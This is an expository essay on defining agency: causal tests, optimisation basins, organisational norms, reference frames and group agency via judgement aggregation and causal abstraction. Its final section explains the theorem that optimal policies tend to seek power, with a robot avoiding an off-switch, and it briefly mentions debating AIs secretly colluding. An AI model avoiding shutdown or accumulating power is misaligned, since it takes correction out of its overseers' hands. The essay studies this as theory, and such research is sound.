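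So it can be a matter of fact whether an object runs a given complicated program, and nearly all objects don't. Every object still runs the program that has only one state, much as every object maximises a constant utility function. An impossibly large fake would also satisfy the definition, and Chalmers leaves others to work out what further condition would exclude it. He accepts that one object can run several programs at once. Shagrir, in *Computation, Implementation, Cognition*, thinks such cases undermine the claim that running the right program is enough for having a mind, since the programs might correspond to different minds.

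Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, objects to relying on what would have happened in other circumstances. He defends a weaker version of Putnam's claim, that every open system matches the trace of a program over a limited time. It does seem odd that unused possibilities could affect what someone feels now. Chalmers mentions Tim Maudlin's puzzle about blocking a connection in an idle part of a system, which seems unlikely to change the system's experience. But agency does depend on what would have happened. If a woman would have crossed the road whether or not her friend was on the other side, she didn't cross it to meet her friend.

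### Changing what actions do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. For example, a firm that sets its price to maximise profit would set a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but there is ice on the floor, so it ends up where it meant to go only 75 per cent of the time and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right 90 per cent of the time. If the mouse goes right, its chance of getting the cheese is

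$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70,$$

and if it goes left, its chance is 0.30. Now move the cheese so that it is on the left 90 per cent of the time. The two chances swap, and a mouse that has had time to learn about the change will start going left. It will also start going left if the cheese stays put but the ice gets so bad that the mouse usually slips.

Kenton and colleagues represent this with a two-layer causal graph. One layer contains what happens on each trial. The mouse's choice $D$ affects its position $X$, which affects whether it gets the cheese, $U$. The other layer contains a mechanism variable for each of these. $\tilde D$ is the mouse's policy, $\tilde X$ is how slippery the ice is, and $\tilde U$ is where the cheese tends to be. Where there are no agents, we usually expect the mechanisms to be independent, since moving cheese, for example, doesn't make ice more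 slippery. But arrows run from $\tilde X$ and $\tilde U$ to $\tilde D$, because the mouse's policy depends on the ice and the cheese. An experimenter can discover these arrows by changing one mechanism while holding the others fixed.

An arrow into a policy isn't enough to show that there is an agent, so the researchers add two checks.

- To find out what the mouse wants for its own sake, make its position irrelevant to whether it gets cheese. It will stop adjusting to the ice, which shows that its position mattered only as a means.
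- To find out whether the mouse changes its policy *because of* what its choices do, make its choices ineffective, so that it ends up in the same place whatever it chooses. It should then stop adjusting to where the cheese is.

Damp contacts can make a thermostat heat warm rooms and leave cold ones alone. On Jørgensen and colleagues' definition, this thermostat is a non-trivial agent with a constant utility function as its goal. Kenton and colleagues' test handles the case by checking whether the policy would still change if the thermostat's choices had no effect. Damp would reverse the policy even with the heater disconnected, so the reversal does not happen for the sake of its effect on the room and is not evidence of agency on their test.

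They also consider a rock that is exactly the right size to block a pipe. Nothing could reduce the flow of water better, but the rock isn't an agent, because it wouldn't grow if the pipe were wider. They think a test based on how briefly one can describe behaviour, like Orseau and colleagues', may wrongly count the rock as an agent, because it considers only what the rock actually does. That seems a little unfair, since "it stays where it is" is also a brief description. Their other objection is stronger. If a system makes only one choice between two options, any description of its behaviour is already so short that mentioning a goal can't make it much shorter, but we can still check whether the system would choose differently in different circumstances.

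### The thermostat and its designers

A thermostat fails this test because it keeps its old policy if someone rewires the heater to cool the room. But if its designers had known that heaters cooled rooms, they would have designed a different thermostat, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat *together with the process that created it* as an agent. They say the same about most AI systems trained by trial and error. Training in a different environment would have produced a different policy, but once training stops, the policy no longer adapts if the effects of its actions change. They conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them.

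This probably puts the bacterium in the same position as the thermostat. If swimming up a sugar gradient began to lead bacteria into poison, an individual bacterium might well keep following the gradient until it died. Over many generations, though, the survivors' descendants would swim differently. The lineage adapts rather than the individual, which biologists who want to call the individual an agent may find hard to accept.

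Whether something counts as an agent also depends on how long we give it to adapt, and the definition sets no time limit. Even people don't adapt at once. If an electrician secretly swaps two light switches, you will press the wrong one at least once. Kenton and colleagues handle this by considering repeated trials and measuring the policy after learning has finished. But the bacterium's lineage would then count as an agent if we allowed a million years for learning, though not if we allowed only an afternoon.

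The proof that the method finds every agent correctly requires strong assumptions. Agents must always respond to a change in the best way, and they must not switch between equally good policies for no reason. The experimenter must also be able to make every change the test requires, which is easier in a computer simulation than in a firm. When two agents share a goal, such as a person and a robot trying to satisfy that person's preferences, the method wrongly reports a single agent.

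### Bottle caps and valleys

If these experiments are impractical, a simpler test might be whether a system makes a difference to an outcome. On this proposal, a system is optimising a quantity if there is much more of that quantity than there would be if the system didn't exist or did something random. Filan's *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* gives two counterexamples. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle far more reliably than no cap would, but it is just a rigid object (Filan credits this example to Abram Demski). And without his liver, Filan would die and stop earning money. His bank balance is therefore much higher than it would be otherwise, but his liver isn't optimising it.

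The definition also leaves out systems that do optimise. In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Filan imagines playing Go and trying hard to win, while the champion Shin Jinseo stands unnoticed behind him, ready to take over if Filan plays badly or vanishes. Removing Filan would make his side more likely to win, but he isn't trying to lose.

A similar case raises a problem for the test of whether a system would change its policy. Suppose a neuroscientist has given the mouse an implant that would force it to keep its old policy if someone moved the cheese, but otherwise does nothing. Nobody moves the cheese, and the mouse runs to the right for the same reason as any other mouse. But it wouldn't adapt if the cheese were moved, so it fails the test. One could answer that the implant isn't part of the mouse, and that the mouse without it would adapt. That seems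 correct, but it means we have to decide what belongs to the system before we can run the test.

Alex Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, doesn't try to separate an agent from what it acts on. He defines an optimising system as a physical process in which part of the world moves predictably towards a small set of target configurations, from anywhere in a broad range of starting points, even if something disturbs it along the way. He calls the range of starting points a basin.

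The bottle cap doesn't meet this definition, at least if the target is a full bottle. The cap keeps water in but won't refill the bottle if someone empties it, so there is no broad basin of partly empty bottles that leads to a full one. A toilet cistern does meet the definition, because its float valve refills it from any level. Death doesn't count as an animal's goal under this definition, because the target has to be small and an animal's matter can make up a dead animal in vastly more ways than a living one.

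The wiki page *Defining optimization* notes that anyone can still name exactly what the system did as its target. Flint's definition limits this by requiring the system to reach the same target from many starting points. A motionless rock in a box stays wherever it starts, so the only target that covers all of its starting points is the whole box. That target is as large as the set of starting points, so the system does no optimising.

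Other stones qualify much more easily under Flint's account. A ball that rolls to the bottom of a valley from anywhere within it moves predictably towards a small target. Flint adds that every basin has an edge, and that a ball outside the valley will roll somewhere else or not at all. *Defining optimization* calls such cases boring rather than mistakes, since most people care about optimisation that is surprising or impressive.

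The account doesn't exclude scattered collections either. Suppose the stone reliably ends up at the bottom of a valley, the thermostat's room reliably returns to 20 degrees, and the stranger in Lima reliably gets home by midnight. Together, the three reliably reach a joint target from a broad range of joint starting points. If each target takes up a thousandth of its basin, the joint target takes up a billionth of the joint basin, which makes the trio look like a far better optimiser than any of its members. Flint can accept this, because he is defining optimisation, not agents. But anyone using his definition to pick out agents has to add something. Kenton and colleagues make a milder version of this complaint when they say he leaves open which part of an optimising system is the agent and which is its environment.

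Filan wants a definition that would let a programmer inspect an algorithm and tell whether it optimises, without running it. He worries about someone unknowingly building an AI system that does its own optimising and then steers the world towards unwelcome outcomes. Reviewing his essay later, he still held that agency is a mechanical fact about how a system works, but said that, as far as he knew, nobody had yet found such a definition.

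One commenter told Filan that there was nothing to find, because things look like agents only while we don't understand them. Bubbles in a pan of boiling water appear, move towards lower pressure, grow, split and vanish, much as bacteria do, but we don't feel sorry for them because we know how they work. Filan answered that he can fully understand a certain simple optimisation algorithm, and build it whenever he likes, and it still seems to him to be optimising.

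### Having norms of one's own

In 2009, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde defined minimal agency by how a system is organised. They require an agent to be an individual, to be the source of its own actions rather than just being moved by outside forces, and to have its own norms, above all that it continue to exist.

The table applies these conditions strictly, so that an agent has to maintain its own boundary and have a stake in its own norms.

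| Case | Is it an individual? | Is it the source of its actions? | Does it have its own norms? | Is it an agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falling stone | It has a surface but does nothing to maintain it | No, gravity pulls it down | No | No |
| Thermostat | It has a casing that somebody else made and repairs | Partly, since it operates its own switch | No, the householder chooses 20 degrees | No |
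| Bacterium | Yes, it builds and repairs its membrane | Yes, it uses its own energy to swim | Yes, if it finds no food, it dies | Yes |
| Firm | Arguably, though people disagree about where it ends | Only through its staff | Arguably, since it must stay solvent | Disputed |
| Stone, thermostat and stranger | No, nothing holds the three together | No, only the members act | No, the stranger has norms but the trio doesn't | No |

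These conditions exclude both the stone and the trio, and they count the individual bacterium as an agent, whereas the test of changing what actions do probably doesn't. This is partly because they depend on something that a list of movements doesn't contain. Assigning the thermostat a goal with the rubber-stamp function doesn't give it anything to lose.

The condition about norms isn't enough on its own to pick out agents. A candle flame also keeps itself going, by melting the wax that feeds it, and it goes out if it fails. But it doesn't change its behaviour when the wax runs low. This suggests that agents also have to be adaptive, meaning that they adjust what they do in light of their norms. Barandiaran and colleagues treat adaptivity as part of having norms, but others list it as a separate condition.

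A drawback of these conditions is that they tie agency closely to life. A chess program that beats every human player chooses its moves and responds to its opponent, but it has no stake in winning and would continue to exist if it lost. On a strict reading, it is no more an agent than the thermostat is. This may suit people who study living things, but it may not suit those who want to predict a powerful machine, since an opponent who treats the program as having no goal will lose to it.

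### The need for a reference frame

David Abel and colleagues argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that applying any of these conditions first requires choices that the system itself doesn't determine. They call a set of such choices a reference frame. They examine four conditions because they list adaptation separately.

The best policy for an agent can depend on where we draw the boundary between the agent and its surroundings. Niels Bohr described a person holding a stick. Depending on what the person is doing, we can sensibly treat the stick as part of the person or as part of the surroundings. Similarly, if a learning program uses a neural network and a random number generator, we can draw the agent's boundary around all of it or just around the last few layers of the network.

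A biologist could object that the bacterium draws its own boundary by building a membrane. The membrane is there whether or not anybody looks at it, but the biologist decided that what a system builds and repairs marks its boundary. By that standard, a hermit crab's borrowed shell isn't part of the crab, even though the crab carries it everywhere and would soon be eaten without it.

**Source of action.** When a wrecking ball knocks down a wall, it seems better to trace the fall to the ball and its operator than to call it an action of the wall. A bird flapping its wings, however, seems to be the source of its own movement. To make this distinction precise, Abel and colleagues use causal models like Kenton and colleagues', in which what counts as the source depends on which variables the modeller includes.

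Kenton and colleagues give an example in which the method's results depend on which variables the model includes. The variables are a blueprint for a thermometer, the thermometer built from it, and whether the thermometer reads correctly. If the model includes all three, the method identifies the blueprint as the decision and a correct reading as the goal. If the modeller leaves out only the blueprint, the method identifies the thermometer as the decision. If she leaves out only the reading, it identifies the thermometer as the goal. They don't think these results contradict one another, because each model is used to answer a different question about the same situation.

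Since every system fits some goal, we need a principle that separates meaningful goals from silly ones. Abel and colleagues suggest, for example, that a rock could have the goal of convincing everybody that it is a rock. We can exclude this goal by requiring goals either to be simple or to help with prediction, but we can't determine from the rock's behaviour which requirement to adopt.

**Adaptation.** A thermostat seems to adapt to the temperature because it turns the heating on when the room gets cold, but in another sense it never adapts, because it follows the same rule all winter. The engineer Lotfi Zadeh wrote in 1963 that every system is adaptive with respect to something, and that what matters is what it is adaptive to. Whether the thermostat adapts depends on which changes in behaviour we count.

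Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical and leave a mathematical definition of reference frames to later work. They call the choice of frame arbitrary, but their examples don't support so strong a claim. Bohr's stick shows that a boundary can reasonably move by the length of a stick, but not that it would be just as reasonable to include a distant object such as the moon.

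### Whether everything becomes an agent again

Physicists accept that velocity depends on a reference frame. If a train travels at 30 metres per second and a passenger walks towards the front at 1 metre per second, she is moving at 1 metre per second relative to her seat and 31 relative to the platform. Each figure is correct in its own frame, and neither is her "real" velocity. It would still be wrong to say that she is moving at 12 metres per second relative to her seat.

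A supporter of the universal view might argue that, if the choice of frame is free, everything is an agent in some frame. That may well be true. But everything is also moving in some frame, and it doesn't follow that everything is moving in any particular one. Write $A(x, F)$ for "$x$ is an agent in frame $F$". The two claims are

$$\forall x\, \exists F\; A(x, F) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \exists F\, \forall x\; A(x, F).$$

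The claim that every object is an agent in some frame lets us choose a different frame for each object, whereas the claim that some frame makes everything an agent requires the same frame for all of them. Some frames do make everything an agent, including any that accepts a constant utility function as a goal and any behaviour as an action. In those frames, calling something an agent gives us no information about it. But it can still be informative in stricter frames, just as the concept of rest is useful even though every object is at rest relative to itself.

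Kenton and colleagues' test can give definite answers once we have chosen what to test and how long to give it to adapt. We could test the object by itself and give it a day, or include whatever produced it and wait as long as necessary.

| Case | By itself, one day | With whatever produced it, no time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Falling stone | No | No |
| Thermostat | No | Yes, because its designers would adapt |
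| Bacterium | Probably not | Yes, because its lineage would adapt |
| Firm | Yes, if its managers learn of the change in time | Yes |
| Stone, thermostat and stranger as one object | Yes, because the stranger would adapt | Yes |
| Three stones as one object | No | No |

The stone isn't an agent in either frame, at least if erosion rather than a person brought it to the cliff. Grouping three stones together doesn't make them an agent, so the test doesn't support the claim that every collection is an agent. The results for the thermostat and the bacterium vary, but we can explain why. An electrician who wants to know whether a thermostat will cope with a rewired heater needs the narrow frame, while someone who wants to know why thermostats work so well with ordinary heaters needs the wide one.

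The trio is more awkward. It passes because the table treats its behaviour as a single variable, and one of its members is a person who responds to changes. A modeller who gave each member its own variable would find that only the stranger adapts within a day, and that she would do the same without the stone and the thermostat. Kenton and colleagues warn that how finely a modeller divides up a system may affect whether she finds agents in it. In their example of a learning program, one part chooses actions and another rates them. In a detailed model, each part is an agent, and in a coarser one the whole program is a single agent. They consider both models accurate. To exclude the trio but keep the learning program, we would need to add the condition that an agent's parts respond to one another.

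The comparison with velocity also has a weak point: nobody has a rule for converting claims about agency from one frame to another. Anyone who knows the passenger's velocity relative to her seat can add 30 to get her velocity relative to the platform, and some quantities, such as how fast she is approaching the passenger in front, are the same in every frame. But knowing that the thermostat isn't an agent by itself doesn't tell us whether it becomes one when we include its designers, unless we also know something about them.

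Some frames are better than others for agency, whereas in physics all frames for steady motion are equally good. Abel and colleagues suggest that we might choose between frames for agency by how well they help us predict or explain, in the spirit of Dennett's intentional stance. If so, we would need a predictive test to choose the frame in which to apply causal and organisational conditions, so the conditions don't replace the predictive tests. But they do let us find that something is not an agent. Once an experimenter has decided what the system is and how long to wait, she can widen the pipe and see whether the rock adapts or lets the water through.

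## When a group behaves as one agent

The universal view counts both a firm and the group of pedestrians on a street at a given moment as agents. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, counts only the firm, because attributing goals to the pedestrians as a group wouldn't help explain what they do. Economists, by contrast, routinely explain what a firm does by treating it as a single decision-maker. List even suggests that a profit-maximising firm may fit the textbook picture of a self-interested rational agent better than any human does.

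He argues from this that if we can't explain a group's behaviour without treating it as an agent, we have a provisional reason to think that it is one, much as physicists believe in electromagnetic fields because they can't explain certain phenomena without them. But someone who knew every employee's habits and opinions might be able to explain a firm's behaviour without mentioning its goals, just as Dennett's Martians can predict human behaviour without mentioning beliefs. So the argument works best for observers with an ordinary amount of information, such as economists.

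In a 2011 book, List and the philosopher Philip Pettit required an agent to have states that represent how things are, states that motivate it, and a capacity to act on both. *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016) explains that they consider these conditions necessary and jointly sufficient, and think companies, trade unions, churches and universities can meet them. List doesn't think working together is enough to make a group an agent. Workers on strike coordinate and may share an aim, but he counts only the individual workers as agents.

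A group may struggle even to have a coherent set of beliefs.

### Three judges and one verdict

Three judges have to decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. By law, he is liable if there was a valid contract and he broke it, and otherwise he isn't.

| | Was there a valid contract? | Did he break it? | Is he liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 2 | no | yes | no |
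| Judge 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each judge is consistent, but if the court settles every question by majority vote, it finds that there was a contract, that the defendant broke it, and that he isn't liable. Legal scholars noticed this problem in the 1980s, and List and Pettit (2002) showed how general it is in *Aggregating sets of judgments*. They call it the discursive dilemma.

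A group's votes can even commit it to something that every member opposes. Suppose three employees who own their company must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. Each thinks they should buy it only if the danger is serious, the guard works and the loss of pay is bearable. Two out of three say yes to each condition, but each employee says no to a different one, so all three oppose the purchase. If the company votes on each condition separately and acts on the results, it will buy the guard anyway. The votes can also be months apart. A political party might vote in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence, and then have to vote in September on whether to cut other spending.

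List and Pettit ask whether some cleverer voting rule would help. They want the group's judgements to be complete, so that it takes a side on every question, as well as consistent, and they want the group to accept whatever follows from the things it accepts. They prove that no rule can guarantee this while meeting three conditions:

- Universal domain: the rule works for any combination of rational individual opinions.
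- Anonymity: it makes no difference which member holds which opinion.
- Systematicity: the rule treats all propositions alike, and decides each one only by what the members think of that proposition.

The three judges show why. Under anonymity and systematicity, whether the court accepts a proposition depends only on how many judges accept it. "There was a contract", "he broke it" and "he isn't liable" each have two supporters, so the court must accept all of them or none. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it accepts none, it must hold that he is liable, since it has to take a side. But that implies there was a contract, which the court has not accepted. The argument extends to any larger odd number of judges if we add them in pairs who disagree about everything. With an even number, the judges can split evenly on liability, and the court must then accept both answers or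 neither. In a companion paper, also called *Aggregating sets of judgments*, List and Pettit compare their theorem with Kenneth Arrow's theorem about combining people's rankings of options, and conclude that neither is a trivial corollary of the other.

Courts and companies do reach coherent views, by giving something up. A court can vote only on the contract and the breach, then infer its verdict from those votes. Here that makes the defendant liable, but it breaks systematicity. A company can let its directors decide, which breaks anonymity. A group can also talk until its members can be ordered from left to right so that, on every question, the people who say yes are all on one side. With an odd number of members, majority voting then yields the opinions of the person in the middle, who is consistent. Or the group can require a larger majority and leave some questions open. For $k$ linked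 questions, a majority of more than $(k-1)/k$ rules out contradictions. With three questions that means more than two-thirds, so all three judges would have to agree, and this court would leave every question open.

A group therefore has coherent views only because of its rules or because its members' opinions happen to match. The pedestrians have no rule for combining their opinions into one. Treating the court that votes on premises as a single reasoner also improves predictions. Polling the judges about liability would lead to the wrong prediction of the verdict, while asking what the court believes about the contract and the breach would lead to the right one. The universal view doesn't distinguish a court that contradicts itself from one that doesn't, because a rubber-stamp function fits both equally well.

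Townsend's *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency* (2013) raises a puzzle about how a group becomes an agent. In Pettit's account, individuals become an agent together by undertaking to reason as a group. But undertaking something looks like an act, which seems to require that the group already be an agent. Perhaps each member can make the undertaking individually, just as two people who aren't yet a married couple can marry by each making a vow.

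### Committees that refuse to swap

Groups can have odd preferences as well as odd beliefs. Suppose John and David share a pizza, and either can veto a swap. These are their utilities for five toppings.

| Topping | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese only | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John and David will swap mushroom for pepperoni, which both prefer. They will never swap either of these for anchovy, because John objects, or anchovy for either of them, because David objects. No utility function over toppings describes this. If refusing to swap in either direction means that two toppings have the same utility, then mushroom and pepperoni each have the same utility as anchovy, and so the same utility as each other. But the pair prefers pepperoni to mushroom. Their preferences are still stable. Nobody can take their money by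 leading them through a series of swaps back to the topping they started with, because every swap they accept leaves both better off.

In *Why Subagents?*, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argued more generally that, with finitely many options, any preferences without cycles match those of some committee whose members each have a utility function and must all agree to a change. He suspects that human choices look more like a committee's than a single maximiser's. This doesn't contradict the proof that every policy maximises something. The rubber-stamp function still fits John and David, since it can reward them for each veto, but it depends on more than the toppings.

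A commenter worried that Wentworth's result proves too much, as the usual results about utility functions seem to. Wentworth replied that having no cycles is a serious constraint. He compared it to the rule that an electron moved around a loop in an electric field has no net gain or loss of energy, which most imaginable fields would break. However, he also lets the modeller split one visible state into several hidden ones, so that being in New York after Washington is a different state from being in New York after Philadelphia. If the modeller can do this freely, it removes any cycle, including the one in which a man pays to swap his way from tea back to tea, so the constraint excludes something only once we have decided which states to count as the same.

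Four years later, a colleague convinced Wentworth that he had been wrong about part of this. The pizza numbers come from the correction, *Why Not Subagents?*, which argues that John and David are missing a chance to gain. John could promise to stop vetoing swaps from mushroom to anchovy, and David could do the same for swaps from anchovy to pepperoni. Together they would then rank all five toppings, from best to worst, as sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese. If pepperoni were offered much more often than anchovy, David would lose from this deal. So they let chance decide whether each promise takes effect, and set the probabilities so that they expect to get anchovy exactly as often as before. The only expected change is less mushroom and more pepperoni, which they both prefer.

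The essay concludes that groups with preferences like these have an incentive to become a single utility maximiser. The argument is intuitive rather than a rigorous proof, and it assumes that the members expect the same offers. Where it holds, a committee's vetoes may show only that nobody has drawn up the contract yet. Such a contract requires members who can make and keep promises, which shareholders can do but stones and thermostats can't.

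### When one agent is a good enough model

Jørgensen and colleagues ask when a simple model containing one agent gives the same answers as a detailed model containing many, a question that applies to courts, committees and firms. Their standard is *causal abstraction*, which requires the simple model to remain correct when someone changes something in the system.

Take a firm. The detailed model has variables for every employee, and the simple one has a single variable for the firm's price. A translation $\tau$ turns detailed outcomes $V$ into simple ones $V^*$, for instance by reading the price off hundreds of small decisions. Another translation, $\omega$, does the same for changes, so that thousands of customers losing interest becomes "demand falls". The simple model is a valid abstraction if, for every change $y$ that $\omega$ covers,

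$$\mathbb{P}_{y}\big(\tau(V)\big) = \mathbb{P}^{*}_{\omega(y)}\big(V^{*}\big).$$

On this account, a group is a collective agent if a valid abstraction represents it by a single variable that responds rationally to a utility function. An abstraction is valid only if making a change in the detailed model and then summarising the result gives the same probabilities as summarising the change and making it in the simple model. A model that merely matched a firm's past prices could fail this test when demand fell.

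The main example is an actor-critic program, which learns by having one part, the actor, choose actions and another, the critic, rate them. The actor's objective is to get high ratings, while the critic's is to give accurate ones, with a penalty based on the square of the difference between predicted and actual reward. Neither part's objective is to get the reward itself.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the actor can push or pull a lever. Pushing opens a door 70 per cent of the time and pulling opens it 20 per cent. A reward follows 90 per cent of the time if the door opens and 10 per cent if it doesn't. The critic does best by rating each action at its average reward, which is $0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.1 = 0.66$ for pushing and 0.26 for pulling, so the actor pushes. If someone rewires the lever so that pulling works better, the ratings change and the actor starts to pull. A single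 agent that wanted the reward itself would make the same choices, whatever the wiring. A model with one reward-seeking agent and no critic is therefore a valid abstraction, as Jørgensen and colleagues prove for two actions and two states.

This explains why such a program seems to have a reason to interfere with the door, even though a standard test for incentives, applied to the detailed model, suggests that neither the actor nor the critic has one. The incentive appears in the simple model. However, the proof assumes a perfect critic. If the critic overestimated the value of pulling, the program would pull, and the simple model would be wrong.

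The actor and the critic act as one agent although they have different goals, whereas two agents with the same goal may fail to do so. Suppose two friends each choose between a dull café and a good one. Both get 2 if they meet at the good café, 1 if they meet at the dull one and 0 if they miss each other. If each expects the other at the dull café, both will go there, because neither can do better by switching alone. One agent controlling both friends would always choose the good café, so the single-agent model wrongly rules out a meeting at the dull one, which could easily happen. The model does work if each friend chooses on the assumption that the other will adapt. Whether two friends with identical goals amount to one agent therefore depends on how they reason about each other.

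### Groups whose members never adapt

Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that some groups can't be non-trivial agents, which are agents whose policy differs between at least two contexts. This holds for any group in which every member has an *independent mechanism*, meaning that it keeps the same policy however the rest of the model works (Proposition 16).

The proposition also assumes that the simple model's summary of whatever the group responds to loses no information, and that every change one can make in the simple model corresponds to some change in the detailed one. Jørgensen and colleagues call an abstraction that meets this second condition *strong*.

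Given these, the proof is short. Any change outside the group in the simple model corresponds to some change in the detailed model. The members keep their policies, so in any given situation each of the group's actions is as likely as before. Because the summary of the situation loses nothing, the same is true in the simple model, so the group's policy hasn't changed.

A thermostat shows why the summary matters. Suppose it heats a room whenever the temperature is below 20 degrees, but the simple model records only whether the room is below 25. In January most rooms below 25 degrees are also below 20, so the thermostat usually heats them. In May most are between 20 and 25, so it usually doesn't. In the simple model, the thermostat's policy seems to change with the season, even though its rule stays the same.

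Under these assumptions, neither a thousand shop-bought thermostats nor three stones form a non-trivial agent. This counts against any version of the aggregate claim meant to be informative, though each of these groups is still an agent relative to a constant utility function. The proposition doesn't apply to a group with even one member that adapts. Jørgensen and colleagues hope results like this could help show that AI systems meant to argue against each other aren't secretly working together, but that would require a stronger theorem if the debaters adjust to one another.

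### Five countries and a thousand voters

Where members do adapt, one can measure how well the single-agent model predicts. Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens between them. Each country votes on how much to pollute, and citizen $i$ of country $c$ has the utility

$$U_{ci} = a_{ci}\,q_c - b_{ci}\,q_c^2 - d_{ci}\,Q^2,$$

where $q_c$ is the country's own pollution and $Q$ is the world's total. Citizens gain from their own country's pollution up to a point, and lose from everyone's. The numbers $a$, $b$ and $d$ vary from person to person. The researchers lowered people's $a$ by different amounts, as a tax or a campaign might, and calculated where the votes would settle, with nobody able to gain by changing their own vote alone.

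The simple model replaces the citizens with five countries, each with a utility function of the same form and its own $A_c$, $B_c$ and $D_c$. A country of this kind pollutes

$$q_c = \frac{A_c}{2B_c} - \frac{D_c}{B_c}\,Q.$$

Jørgensen and colleagues estimated $D_c/B_c$ for each country and then held it fixed. They trained a neural network on 1,000 simulated changes in citizens' preferences to turn each change into a value of $A_c/B_c$ for each country, and tested it on 500 new changes. The baseline prediction was that pollution would stay at its level before the preferences changed.

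They tried three voting systems. In Vickrey–Clarke–Groves voting, citizens report their preferences, payments give them a reason to report honestly, and the country picks the level with the highest total utility. In median voting, the country picks the middle vote. In the random dictator system, it picks one citizen at random and follows that person's preferences.

| Voting system | Error of the baseline | Error of the single-agent model | Model compared with baseline |
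|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves | 1.254 | 0.062 | 95.0% lower |
| Median | 1.248 | 0.142 | 88.6% lower |
| Random dictator | 4.645 | 5.077 | 9.3% higher |

The top result follows from the set-up, because the sum of the citizens' utilities has exactly the form that the simple model gives a country. The countries are therefore guaranteed to be collective agents, and the small remaining error comes from fitting the model. This case was a check that the method finds an agent where there is one. The result for median voting is more informative, because the set-up did not guarantee that the countries would fit the model.

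It is easy to read too much into the random dictator result, because the country may behave very much like an agent between draws even though it lacks a stable goal from one draw to the next. Once it has drawn its dictator, it pursues that citizen's goal, which is coherent. The model has to predict a single figure without knowing who will be drawn, so chance presumably accounts for much of its error and much of the baseline's.

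There is a more serious problem with the other two results. Rearranging the equation for a country's pollution gives

$$\frac{A_c}{B_c} = 2\left(q_c + \frac{D_c}{B_c}\,Q\right).$$

The model can supply preferences that would produce any five pollution levels. It would fit five countries that set their pollution by throwing dice just as well after the event, which is the trivial ascription again. The model is testable because it has to predict new cases without adjusting $D_c/B_c$ as it goes. Even so, a network that predicted pollution directly, without attributing goals to countries, might have done equally well. Jørgensen and colleagues compare their model only with the assumption that nothing changes, whereas Orseau and colleagues' approach would also require comparing it with a description of the countries as devices.

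Jørgensen and colleagues present the simulation as a proof of concept, and say that the form of a country's utility is a modelling choice that may not suit every voting system. The simulation succeeds on those terms by showing that one can measure how well a group fits a single goal, and that the result can depend on how the group makes its decisions. It isn't evidence about real countries, because it describes each citizen with only three coefficients.

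### What the group description leaves out

A firm does well by this standard if an economist can predict its price from its costs and customers without knowing who sits on the board. If half the directors leave and her predictions still hold, she has learned something from the firm's goal that she couldn't have learned from a list of the old directors' goals. List adds that quarrels inside the firm don't matter as long as we still need to treat the whole firm as an agent to explain what it does. But a firm that settles each question by a separate majority vote may commit itself to lower prices, higher wages and higher profit margins in successive meetings, and an economist who assumes it has a single plan will often be wrong.

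The trio of stone, thermostat and stranger passes the formal definition. A model that only relabels the detailed one is always a valid abstraction, and the stranger's goal can serve as the trio's, since the other two do nothing that affects it. The definition doesn't require the abstract model to be simpler than the detailed one. If we added that requirement, the trio would fail, at least when we want to predict all three members, because we would still need the stone's position, the thermostat's setting and the stranger's plans.

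But if we only want to know where the stranger goes, we can ignore the stone and the thermostat and give the trio her goal, much as the model of the learning program ignores the critic. However, the actor would stop tracking the reward without the critic, whereas the stranger doesn't need the stone. So it seems reasonable to count an aggregate as an agent only if each member makes a difference to what the whole pursues. Applied strictly, this rule also excludes a firm with one employee who does nothing, and counts the slightly smaller firm without him instead. Economists can accept this result because the two firms charge the same price.

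## What can be inferred from calling something an agent

An economist treats a firm as an agent in order to infer things such as what it will charge when its costs rise. Researchers in agent foundations want inferences that hold for every kind of agent, including machines nobody has built yet. Two of the best known are that agents tend to keep their options open and that capable agents have a model of the world. Both come from theorems, so we can check which assumptions each one depends on.

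### Keeping options open

If a robot at a fork goes left, it reaches a switch that turns it off for good. If it goes right, it reaches a corridor and can settle in either of two rooms. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proved that we can infer something about what the robot will probably do even if we don't know its goal.

They assume that a reward function gives each state a number and that the robot follows an optimal policy. Suppose also that this policy maximizes the robot's average reward over the long run, so only where the robot ends up matters. Let being off, the red room and the blue room be worth 1, 2 and 3 in some order. Of the six possible orders, going left is best in the two where being off is worth 3, and going right is best in the other four.

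The general argument works by swapping rewards. Take any reward function $R$ that makes left the better choice, and exchange the reward for being off with the reward for the red room. Right is now better. So each rearrangement of the rewards that favours left has a partner that favours right, and

$$\#\{R' : \text{only right is optimal}\} \;\ge\; \#\{R' : \text{only left is optimal}\},$$

where $R'$ runs over all the ways of rearranging the rewards in $R$ among the states. This holds whenever the long-run outcomes available on the right include a copy of those available on the left. With a thousand rooms on the right and a different reward for each outcome, only one rearrangement in 1,001 favours the switch. Turner and colleagues apply the result to Pac-Man. A player who runs into a ghost is stuck with one final screen, while a player who stays alive can still reach thousands of outcomes,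 so most reward functions favour staying alive, even though most of them look nothing like the game's real score.

*Convergence Towards World-Models* concludes from this that we can expect an agent whose values we don't know to pursue power. That conclusion needs several further assumptions. A robot that cares only about its next step just compares the switch with the corridor, so the rooms beyond give it no extra reason to go right. The theorem also counts every rearrangement of the rewards equally, but, as Turner and colleagues acknowledge, designers don't choose rewards by shuffling them. A designer could deliberately make a robot that likes being off. The theorem covers only optimal policies in environments with finitely many states, though Turner and colleagues expect the main conclusions to hold more widely.

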